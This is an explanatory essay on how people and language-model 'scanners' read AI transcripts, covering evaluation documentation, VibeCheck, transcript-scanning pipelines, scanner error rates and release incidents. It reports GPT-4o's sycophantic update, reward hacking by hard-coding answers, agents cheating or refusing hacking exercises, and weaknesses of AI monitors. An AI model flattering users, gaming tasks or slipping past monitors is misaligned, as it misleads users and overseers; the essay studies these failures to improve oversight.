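Recent evaluations are still poorly documented. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched 9,172 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. Using keywords and three language models, they flagged 1,891 as papers in which people had judged long-form text, such as dialogue, summaries or stories. They read 356 of these, from 2024 and 2025, by hand and found that 284 fit the criteria.

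For each of the 284 papers, a reader marked which of 20 facts it reported, such as how many people had judged the outputs and how the researchers had recruited them. Any information about a fact earned credit, but the median paper still reported only 7. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Mei and colleagues accept that some facts don't apply to every study, but they would expect most studies to report about 15 or 16.

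| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which qualities the readers judged | 98% |
| How many outputs they judged | 85% |
| How many readers there were | 77% |
| The guidelines the readers received | about 50% |
| Agreement between readers | 46% |
| What the readers were paid | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| A power analysis to set the number of outputs | 0% |

Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three readers and 170 outputs, and the number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040. Using three readers seems to be a convention that few people justify. No paper had used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. A team that expects readers to prefer its new model 60% of the time needs roughly 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 50 comparisons, the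 chance is less than one in three, and the team may wrongly conclude that readers see no difference.

When a paper doesn't mention a step, nobody outside the team can tell whether the researchers skipped it. They may have trained their readers well, for example, and cut the paragraph about it to save space.

Mei and colleagues also measured their own agreement. After three weeks of training, three team members answered the codebook's questions about five papers, and the team compared their answers with answers the two lead authors had agreed on. On yes-or-no questions, the answers matched 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. On two kinds of multiple-choice question, kappa was 0.52 and 0.46. So even trained readers reached only moderate agreement on whether a paper contains a certain fact, which seems much easier to judge than whether a reply is condescending.

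At that rate, a reader would disagree with the lead authors on about 4 of the 20 facts in a typical paper. Some of these errors would cancel out, and they are too small to explain the gap between 7 and 15. Most papers had only one reader, though a lead author checked 105 of the papers that others had read.

The paper also includes a sample paragraph to show other researchers how to report such a study. The sample gives a kappa of 0.54 on the yes-or-no questions and only 0.25 to 0.3 on multiple choice, which differs from the agreement figures elsewhere in the paper. This mistake is awkward in a paper about careful reporting, but anyone can find it because the team published both sets of figures.

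A smaller share of this research now includes human evaluation. Mei and colleagues counted it in 61% of the papers on long-form text in 2023 and 43% in 2025. Researchers increasingly use the remaining human judgements to check model readers, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how those papers document the judgements.

### What the datasheet asks for

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is the most developed attempt to fix this. Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz introduced it in 2021, and Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, describe the latest version, an online form in five parts. It covers:

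- where to find the study's report and materials
- the systems under evaluation, including their task and languages
- the sample of outputs, the readers and the design of the experiment
- each quality that readers judged, with its definition and the possible answers
- ethics

On the form, researchers record whether the readers were experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether any of the researchers served as readers. They give the exact name and definition of each quality as the readers saw it, and separately the matching name in a standard list, so that others can tell whether two studies of "fluency" measured the same thing. Other questions cover agreement between readers and each reader's agreement with their own earlier answers.

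*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 of the original questions for a shorter list. One of them is what the evaluators see while they work. In the museum example, an outsider could learn from the answer whether the readers had seen the tool calls and could have caught the false claim.

Ideally, researchers complete the form and file it publicly before they collect any judgements, which is called preregistration. After that they should not change the design, though they can correct details such as the final number of readers. Preregistration stops a team from trying several definitions of warmth and reporting the one under which its own model wins. Researchers can also fill in the form after collecting judgements, which still helps others repeat the study but doesn't prevent this selective reporting.

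Belz and Thomson admit that the datasheet takes time to fill in, especially at first, but believe the benefits far outweigh this. A datasheet also can't fix a bad measure. If a scoring script contains an error, a second team using it will reproduce the error. The script that Plátek and colleagues received wrongly dropped some answers when a sentence had several highlighted phrases, though this affected less than 4% of the data. They noticed the error because the original team had shared the code.

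### Does a protocol block discovery?

Defenders of close reading have a serious objection to protocols fixed in advance. Researchers have to decide beforehand what readers should look for, but close reading is meant to find what nobody knew to look for. With the Cybench hacking exercises, for example, a strict scoring protocol would have given the team the low scores but no explanation.

The usual answer is that researchers can explore first and record how they did it. Mei and colleagues worked this way. Two of them separately applied a draft codebook to five papers, discussed where they differed, and revised the categories or added new ones based on the papers. They did this four times before settling on 37 questions, including a core set of 20. Much of the final protocol therefore came from open-ended reading, and the paper describes the process.

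A reader of transcripts could keep a simple log of which transcripts she opened, why she chose them, what she noticed, and which ones contained nothing of interest. Logging the uneventful transcripts matters most, because it would show how often she found nothing, and it takes little effort. Once she has defined a behaviour, she should count it in transcripts she hasn't read before, because the ones that gave her the idea are bound to contain it.

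But a log probably can't make noticing repeatable, since a colleague who opened the same transcripts in the same order might notice something else. Others can still use the log to see what the first reader did and judge how much she searched before her discovery, and they can repeat the count that follows.

A reading can be evidence even without a recorded protocol. When a reader reports something that a model did once, a sceptic can check the transcript, and it would be odd to dismiss the finding because she had followed no protocol. The strict view that a reading without a protocol is no evidence at all is much more convincing for claims that no single transcript can settle, such as how common a behaviour is or how two models compare.

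Full documentation takes time, and Mei and colleagues accept that a team which changes its model every few days may reasonably put speed first, as long as it is open about the trade-off. A developer who spends an afternoon choosing between two models for her own use hardly needs a datasheet. But a company that tells its customers that testers found a new model clearer should at least say how many testers there were, what they read and whether they knew which model had written it.

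## The case for having models do the reading

A protocol does not help if nobody has time to read the transcripts. When Dubois and colleagues tested agents on the 40 Cybench hacking exercises, they ran each exercise ten times and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At about 3.5 characters a token, an attempt that used its whole allowance would fill nearly 3,000 pages. Few attempts probably came near that, but the team's database for studying refusals held 1,247 transcripts, and another British study of agents covered 6,390. If the average transcript ran to 30 pages, one person reading a page a minute would need about 16 working weeks to get through the 1,247.

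Some researchers therefore want people to read a few transcripts and language models to read and judge the rest. Model readers are particularly useful when a definition changes. Someone who has marked 1,000 transcripts by hand and then realises that her definition of refusal was too narrow has to start again, whereas with a model reader she can edit the definition and rerun the model overnight. Another team can also copy her instructions, which partly answers the critics who want a recorded protocol.

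*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to have a language model monitor an agent by reading its actions, its reasoning or both. Some monitors have to block an action before it causes harm, and a person could hardly read fast enough to do that.

Researchers have used models as readers for quite different jobs, from proposing what to look for in outputs to standing in for a particular user. The evidence that models do these jobs well is uneven.

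### Letting a model propose the differences

Noticing something that nobody has named seems to be the hardest part of close reading to hand over to a model. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tried to automate it in *VibeCheck* for the single purpose of finding how two models' answers differ. In their system, also called VibeCheck, a "vibe" is a scale with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly.

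In each round, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, in batches of five, and lists how the answers differ. The system keeps the traits that come up most often. Two other models then judge a larger set of answers. For each trait, they score a pair of answers 1 if model A's ranks higher, −1 if it ranks lower, and 0 if the two are alike or the trait doesn't apply. Model judges can favour an answer because of its position, so each judge scores every pair in both orders. If the order changes its score, the system records a 0 for that judge.

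Dunlap and colleagues set three requirements for a useful trait:

- **It is well defined.** Different judges put the same answer higher. VibeCheck drops a trait if Cohen's kappa between its two judges is below 0.2.
- **It tells the models apart.** The test is the average score over all prompts. If model A is friendlier on 60 prompts out of 100, less friendly on 20 and level on 20, the average is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. VibeCheck drops traits that score too close to zero.
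- **It predicts what users prefer.** A statistical model tries to work out from the trait scores which answer the user chose. VibeCheck measures this for the surviving traits but doesn't use it to filter them.

GPT-4o then looks for new traits in the pairs that the surviving traits failed to tell apart. After three to five rounds, further traits hardly reduce the errors.

The main trial used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Dunlap and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, used more bold and italic type, and commented much less on ethics. Using the traits it found, VibeCheck identified which model had written which answer with 80% accuracy and predicted the user's vote with 61% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50% in both cases.

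For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o for ten common differences between language models and used that fixed list instead. That list was enough to identify the model 72% of the time and predict the vote 61% of the time. Reading the outputs therefore helped VibeCheck tell the models apart, but made almost no difference to how well it predicted users' preferences.

The paper's figures for image captions are much higher. VibeCheck identified the model 99% of the time and predicted the preferred caption 89% of the time. But no people had voted on the captions, so two language models supplied the preferences. The 89% shows that models' judgements of style predict models' judgements of quality, but not whether they predict people's preferences.

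Dunlap and colleagues also checked their system, VibeCheck, against people. An earlier study had 200 annotators compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and drew ten characteristic differences from their reading. VibeCheck found most of them, such as ChatGPT's formal tone and its lack of personal anecdotes. The two it missed were that ChatGPT keeps strictly to the question while people stray from it, and that ChatGPT may make up facts. The second is surely the one users would most want to know. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is the reason for both omissions, since they concern weaknesses of GPT models.

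The judges could be unreliable even on simple traits. Among the ten main traits in the Chatbot Arena trial, kappa ranged from 0.64 for bold and italic type down to 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns, which a short program could have counted exactly. Running VibeCheck again can also produce different traits. A current model might well notice more than GPT-4o, which is now old, but confirming this would require a new comparison with human readers.

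### From reading by hand to a tested scanner

A model reader has an easier job when a person has already noticed the behaviour and only needs to know how common it is. For this, Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs and personal data.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into signs that a reader could point to.
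5. Build a scanner that looks for those signs.
6. Test the scanner against correct labels, which usually come from people.
7. Use the results, either to fix a problem at once or as data for statistics.

The scanner comes late in this list, and Dubois and colleagues warn that it is tempting to rush the reading before it. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), introduces the software for these steps, which the institute built with the company Meridian Labs. Inspect Scout can run a scanner over thousands of transcripts in parallel and has some ready-made scanners, including one for refusals and one for attempts to use tools that aren't available.

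A longer list of words would have helped the keyword search in the Cybench case, but it could not have solved the problem. An agent that drops the task and does something else leaves no keywords to match, while one that writes "sorry, I mistyped the address" triggers a match without refusing anything. Keyword search also can't distinguish an agent that objects once and then solves the exercise from one that never starts. It works best on fixed messages that a computer produces, such as "command not found".

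The team therefore gave its four written categories to a model reader. They had it read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later, though they had considered the cheaper option of letting it stop at the first sign of refusal. They tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and found that it sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of classifying the attempt. They had to tell it more clearly that its job was to grade somebody else's work.

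Dubois and colleagues recommend other precautions against such errors. Scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript, so the instructions should require them to cite the passage they are describing. Scanners should also give their reasoning before their verdict, which makes confusion easier to spot. Long transcripts may need splitting, because models tend to overlook things in the middle.

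To test the scanner, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand. On 400 of them, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the scanner flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

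A perfect scanner scores 1, so this is an excellent result, though it rests on one person's labels. The description of the test also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in the next. The discrepancy matters because Dubois and colleagues advise retesting a scanner whenever its model changes.

When the team reviewed the results, they found agents that had given up and blamed an unsolvable exercise or a broken computer. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the same labelled set. A fresh set would have been a stricter test, since the team had changed the definition to suit these transcripts. The case still shows a strength of the method, because once a person had found the gap in the definition by reading, the scanner could apply the new wording to every transcript.

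### Judging for a particular user

Whether an explanation is too long often depends on who is asking, unlike whether an agent refused. Itzhak and colleagues built a pipeline that tries to account for this. It starts with a short description of a user, such as "I'm a novice Python student". A model turns the description into a profile of what that person would ask and what they would value in an answer. A model then rewrites standard coding problems as this user might phrase them, and model judges compare two models' answers from the user's point of view.

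If only one answer passes the problem's automatic tests, that answer wins. Otherwise the judges compare the answers on qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's work, and the pipeline gives more weight to the qualities that user cares about more. The judges see each pair in both orders, as in VibeCheck.

The beginner whose preference switched from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-5.1 was one of four profiles the researchers wrote. The table gives the share of comparisons GPT-5.1 won with each profile on the same problems.

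| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The personal rewrites brought the four users' verdicts closer together. GPT-5.1 gained most with the beginner, but its large lead with the advanced developer shrank. The verdicts may have converged because a prompt that states what the user wants lets both models adapt to it. It is hard to be sure, since the rewriting changed the length, context, constraints and requested style at the same time.

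The percentages also depend on the model judges. The judges agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons on average, but their Fleiss's kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two judges) was only 0.39. To see whether people would reach the same verdicts, Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students make 12 comparisons each. On the original prompts, the students agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80) and almost as well with the model judges (0.78).

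That is encouraging, but the students judged only 32 different comparisons. The researchers had also chosen comparisons that had shorter answers and on which at least two model judges agreed, which probably explains why the models seem to agree better with people than with each other. Only eight comparisons used prompts rewritten for a user. Agreement on those was lower, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. None of the 32 compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B. The jump from 3% to 77% therefore shows how model judges choose when they play the role of a beginner, and real beginners might disagree.

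### Models on both sides of the conversation

Anthropic's automated behavioural audits use models to produce the transcripts as well as to read them. An auditor model receives a short instruction, such as to find out whether the model under test will help hide a fraud. The auditor simulates the user and the results of any tool calls, and adapts its approach over many turns. Another model then scores the transcript for a list of worrying behaviours. In October 2025 Anthropic released an open-source version called Petri, which it had tried on 14 models with 111 such instructions, producing at least 1,554 conversations.

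An audit like this can cover far more situations than a team typing prompts by hand, and people can go straight to the worst-scoring transcripts. But its coverage depends on the instructions and on the range of situations the auditor can generate. The model under test may also recognise an invented situation as a test.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a scanner's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, and 1% of them contain a false claim like the one about the museum's website. Its scanner flags 90% of those transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

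| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No false claim | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 flags, only 90 are correct, or about 31%. The harmless transcripts are so numerous that 2% of them outnumber nearly all the real cases. In general, if a share p of transcripts contains the behaviour, the scanner detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

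precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 10% of the transcripts contained false claims, 83% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. Dubois and colleagues sensibly recommend a test set that includes every category, even rare ones, but such a set usually contains a much larger share of the behaviour than the full collection does. Precision and F1 will therefore be higher in the test than in use.

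Flags that are right 31% of the time are good enough for finding examples. Reading the 288 flagged transcripts will turn up 90 false claims, compared with about three expected in 288 transcripts chosen at random. But the number of flags is misleading if nobody reads those transcripts and the company reports that 2.9% of conversations contain a false claim, when the true figure is 1%.

The company can correct the estimate if it knows the scanner's error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of transcripts flagged, and divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

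(0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

But the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company tested the scanner on 400 harmless transcripts and it wrongly flagged eight, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. At 3%, false alarms alone would produce about 300 flags, more than the scanner raised, so the company would have no evidence that the behaviour occurred at all.

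A second model could check the flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about four of the 198 wrong ones, so about 95% of the confirmed flags would be right. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the second may confirm most of the wrong flags.

Missed cases are harder to deal with. Ten false claims remain among the 9,712 unflagged transcripts, so a person picking from these at random would read nearly a thousand for each false claim she found.

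### What a model reader overlooks

The museum example assumes that the scanner detects 90% of cases, but detection varies with the behaviour. Dubois and colleagues report promising results for explicit signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and less success with subtle ones. An agent is easy to catch when it writes "I'll just hard-code the expected answers", but much harder to catch when it does the same thing under an innocent-looking comment in its code. The near-perfect score on refusals, which the team considers relatively objective, is therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner would find condescension.

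UK AISI used a model reader to look for cases where an agent cheated by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. The team revised the reader several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. They present the resulting figures as lower bounds, which is appropriately cautious. The check can also underestimate how many cases the reader misses, because it includes only cheating that people noticed and so leaves out any that is too subtle for both people and the model.

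A model reader also looks mainly for what its instructions describe. A model scanning for refusals can correctly record that an agent never refused, yet miss a source the agent invented in the same transcript. A defender of close reading would object that benchmarks have the same limit, and that reading was meant to overcome it.

Models can also look for things that nobody has defined in advance. Dubois and colleagues suggest an "other" category, with an explanation, for transcripts that fit none of the definitions. They also suggest starting with a broad request, such as to identify any errors, or asking a model to find patterns across a whole database. VibeCheck goes further and starts with no list of traits. These methods do find things, so models can do more than count. But a model asked for anything unusual has to decide what is unusual, and VibeCheck missed invented facts while reporting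 in three different ways that ChatGPT's answers were longer or more thorough.

The most worrying possibility is that a model reader shares the faults of the model it reads. Dubois and colleagues note that model judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. A model that finds a bad argument convincing may also not object when another model makes it. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), UK AISI has warned that models of one family may have similar blind spots. The institute faced this problem in practice when OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of other OpenAI models. UK AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

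Using models from several companies as readers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks unless someone has checked that they make different mistakes. Transcripts on which the models disagree are good ones for a person to read.

More information does not always help a model reader. Exame reports that in a UK AISI simulation, a model reader missed more of another model's violations when it could see that model's full reasoning. More generally, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

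### The work left for people

People still have to supply the standard for testing a model reader. For a plain fact, such as whether a command succeeded, a program or one careful person can supply that standard. For harmfulness or tone, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human readers, because people will often disagree. Ideally, these readers should not know the scanner's verdict or what the researcher hopes to find. A model cannot settle whether a chatbot sounds patronising to its users, though it can learn to predict what they will say.

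At a page a minute and 30 pages each, one person would need five weeks to label 400 transcripts and 16 weeks to read all 1,247. The team saves much more time later, when it runs the same scanner on next month's transcripts. But somebody has to test the scanner again if its model changes or if the agents begin to refuse in new ways. Dubois and colleagues found it hard to decide how many transcripts to label, and they say the question still needs research.

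People also need to read some transcripts that no scanner has flagged. Dubois and colleagues recommend this as a way to measure how many cases a scanner misses. It is slow when the behaviour is rare, but someone who reads only flagged transcripts sees only the kinds of behaviour that somebody has already thought to look for. A person found the agents that blamed a broken computer by going back to the transcripts after the scanner had scored 99%.

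## Whether readers notice real faults that tests miss

When a release goes wrong, AI companies sometimes publish an account of who noticed the problem and what the tests showed at the time. These accounts are the best evidence on whether readers find real faults, although companies wrote most of them about their own releases and with hindsight.

### The GPT-4o update that "felt" off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of review that an update goes through before release:

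- **Offline evaluations** run the model on fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- **Spot checks** have experienced model designers spend a long time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks" and uses them to catch what the other methods might miss.
- **Safety evaluations** mostly cover harm that a malicious user could do, along with sensitive topics such as suicide. These can block a launch.
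- **Small A/B tests** give the update to a few users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they commented on its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it decided to release the update.

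Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, which helps explain why it missed the problem, since a model trained to earn those ratings will do well on a test that counts them.

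Former and current employees remember the testers being more specific. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because overruling a correct diagnosis is much harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease.

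The case is good evidence that readers can notice a fault that a company's tests miss, but weaker evidence that only readers could have found it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although people there had discussed the risk for some time and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

The readers' own record is also imperfect. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes the March one. That version had presumably gone through spot checks as well, so either the testers missed its flattery or the company overruled them then too.

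The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting tests over the vibe checks, and OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to give spot checks more weight and to block a launch over personality or honesty problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in trial stage for early user feedback, promised to announce even subtle updates, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

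### Counting goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the replies asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, an increase that no drop in test scores had revealed.

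A rise of 175% can still leave a word very rare, and OpenAI was not especially worried. But staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and a second analysis found that the creatures were concentrated in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it, and the one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per reply, that makes goblins about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it:

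(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Part of the difference came from this personality's instructions to use playful language. The rest came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the score meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same problem. The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written replies as training material.

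OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

In this case, a person noticed a pattern, a word count confirmed it, and an investigation found the cause. The pattern was easier to confirm because a computer can count mentions of goblins. The users' original complaint was about overfamiliarity, which the word count could neither confirm nor refute. Once people started looking for other creatures, they also had to check that each one was a real verbal tic. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

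### How common was "spiritual bliss"?

Researchers at Anthropic noticed that when they let two copies of a Claude model talk freely, the conversation often turned mystical. The copies thanked each other, used Sanskrit terms and spiritual emoji, and sometimes ended in pages of near silence. Anthropic's Kyle Fish told Rodriguez that the models "pretty consistently seemed to land" in this state, which he and his colleagues came to call a "spiritual bliss attractor state". In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher described it as the default outcome for the models they looked at, especially Opus.

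"Consistently" and "default" are claims about frequency, which Anthropic later measured for the Mythos Preview system card by running 200 self-conversations of 30 turns each per model. It found the bliss ending in 32% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

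An ending that occurs in about a third of conversations is common but hardly the default. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, though. Researchers first described the pattern in Opus 4, a slightly earlier model, and the rate depends on the opening instruction, the length of the conversation and what counts as bliss. For example, the 32% doesn't include pairs of copies that would have turned mystical at turn 40.

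The readers were right that the pattern existed, and Anthropic could hardly have counted it before somebody described it. But only the count showed that newer models had lost it, so anyone still relying on the original impression would be wrong about every recent Claude model. It is also debatable whether the pattern was a fault.

### Faults in the test itself

Reading sometimes reveals a problem with the evaluation, as it did with the refusals on Cybench. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a larger case.

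In the study behind that summary, the UK AI Security Institute had agents built on nine models attempt 71 hacking exercises ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. In each exercise the agent had to find a hidden piece of text (a flag) and submit it with a tool. The newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the exercises at least once in ten attempts. The team then read a sample of failed attempts from ten exercises, looking particularly for signs of bugs and agents performing below their ability.

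One model, which the institute calls B4, kept refusing to do the exercises. Several others gave up after a while, including A1, which did so in a letter that began "My dearest friend". The readers also noticed that some models seldom used their reasoning mode, even though the team had set it to "high".

The team then measured what it had noticed and found that about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of an apology for being unable to comply. B4 usually sent the apology through the submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The institute couldn't say how good B4 was at hacking, because B4 had not tried in at least 30% of its attempts. Mistaking refusal for inability is a serious error when assessing danger, since a model that refuses may prove capable once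 somebody finds a way around the refusals.

A simple automatic check of transcript length would also have exposed B4, because so many of its transcripts were almost the same length. The team could have run that check without reading anything, but it had read the transcripts before it decided what to measure. In one scan, the team tested a hunch "for fun" that A1 used unusually emotional or idiomatic language. A1 used such language in about 30% of its messages, and no other model used emotional language.

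These checks confirmed the readers' suspicions, but a team tends to check its stronger suspicions first. The institute acknowledges that its procedure was loose. Its readers had no protocol for recording whether each transcript contained a feature, and they hadn't drawn the sample in a way that could show how common a feature was.

### Users who noticed before the company did

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, but the reports continued, and it opened an investigation late that month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

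From 5 August, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. On 25 August a second bug began inserting odd tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. A third bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

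Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an attempt could go wrong partway through and still pass. Its privacy rules often kept engineers, the people best able to diagnose the problem, from reading the relevant conversations.

The users' main advantage was probably their number. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the score on a test made of single requests drops by less than one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. But users send far more requests than any test does, and the bad answers were concentrated among some users, because someone whose request went to a wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up questions. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least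 one message misrouted.

In early August more than 99% of requests to Sonnet 4 were going to the right servers, so some of the people who complained were probably using a model that was working normally.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code complained for weeks and, at first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

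- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short.

Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a drop of 3%. By contrast, Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly worse results with the reduced reasoning, but the company misjudged what its users wanted and accepted those results for the sake of speed.

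The employees' failure to notice weakens the case for close reading, since they were expert users who worked with the model every day. They missed the problem partly because many of them were using a different version of the tool from the public one. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

### A week of suspicions

OpenAI's Codex team has come closest to publishing its hits and false alarms together. In the autumn of 2025, users increasingly reported that Codex was performing worse, but the team saw no decline in its own use or its main statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week listing possible causes and checking each one, while the team sorted through more than 100 user reports a day.

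| Suspicion | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Some hardware gives worse results | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which the team removed |
| Replacing a long conversation with a summary harms the work | True, and more sessions were using summaries |
| Codex deletes files when an edit fails | It sometimes deleted and recreated them, which is risky if something interrupts it |
| Answers change language in mid-sentence | A real bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
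| Tasks take longer than before | No general slowdown, though the model sometimes retried a step with ever longer time limits |
| Recent changes to the instructions made Codex worse | No effect |
| Turning on web search makes Codex worse | No effect |
| Newer versions of the program are worse | Equal performance |

The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. Users had noticed several real but small problems, and some of the general impression that Codex was getting worse may have had no cause in the software. The table, unusually, includes the suspicions that turned out to be wrong, but it doesn't give a success rate for readers, because the engineers raised some of the suspicions themselves and nobody counted how many of the daily reports were right.

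### Complaints that did not hold up

In August 2024 many people said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. The developers of aider, a coding tool, had run the same benchmark on the model since its launch, mostly to test small changes to aider's prompts. *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (aider, 2024) plots all the comparable runs and finds no noteworthy decline. Anthropic said that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024).

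This was probably a false alarm, though the evidence is not conclusive. Aider reached the model through Anthropic's API, so its benchmark would not have detected a change that affected only the chat website. Benchmark scores also typically vary by about 2% in either direction between identical runs, so the benchmark would not have revealed a fault like the one of 5 August 2025, which initially affected 0.8% of requests.

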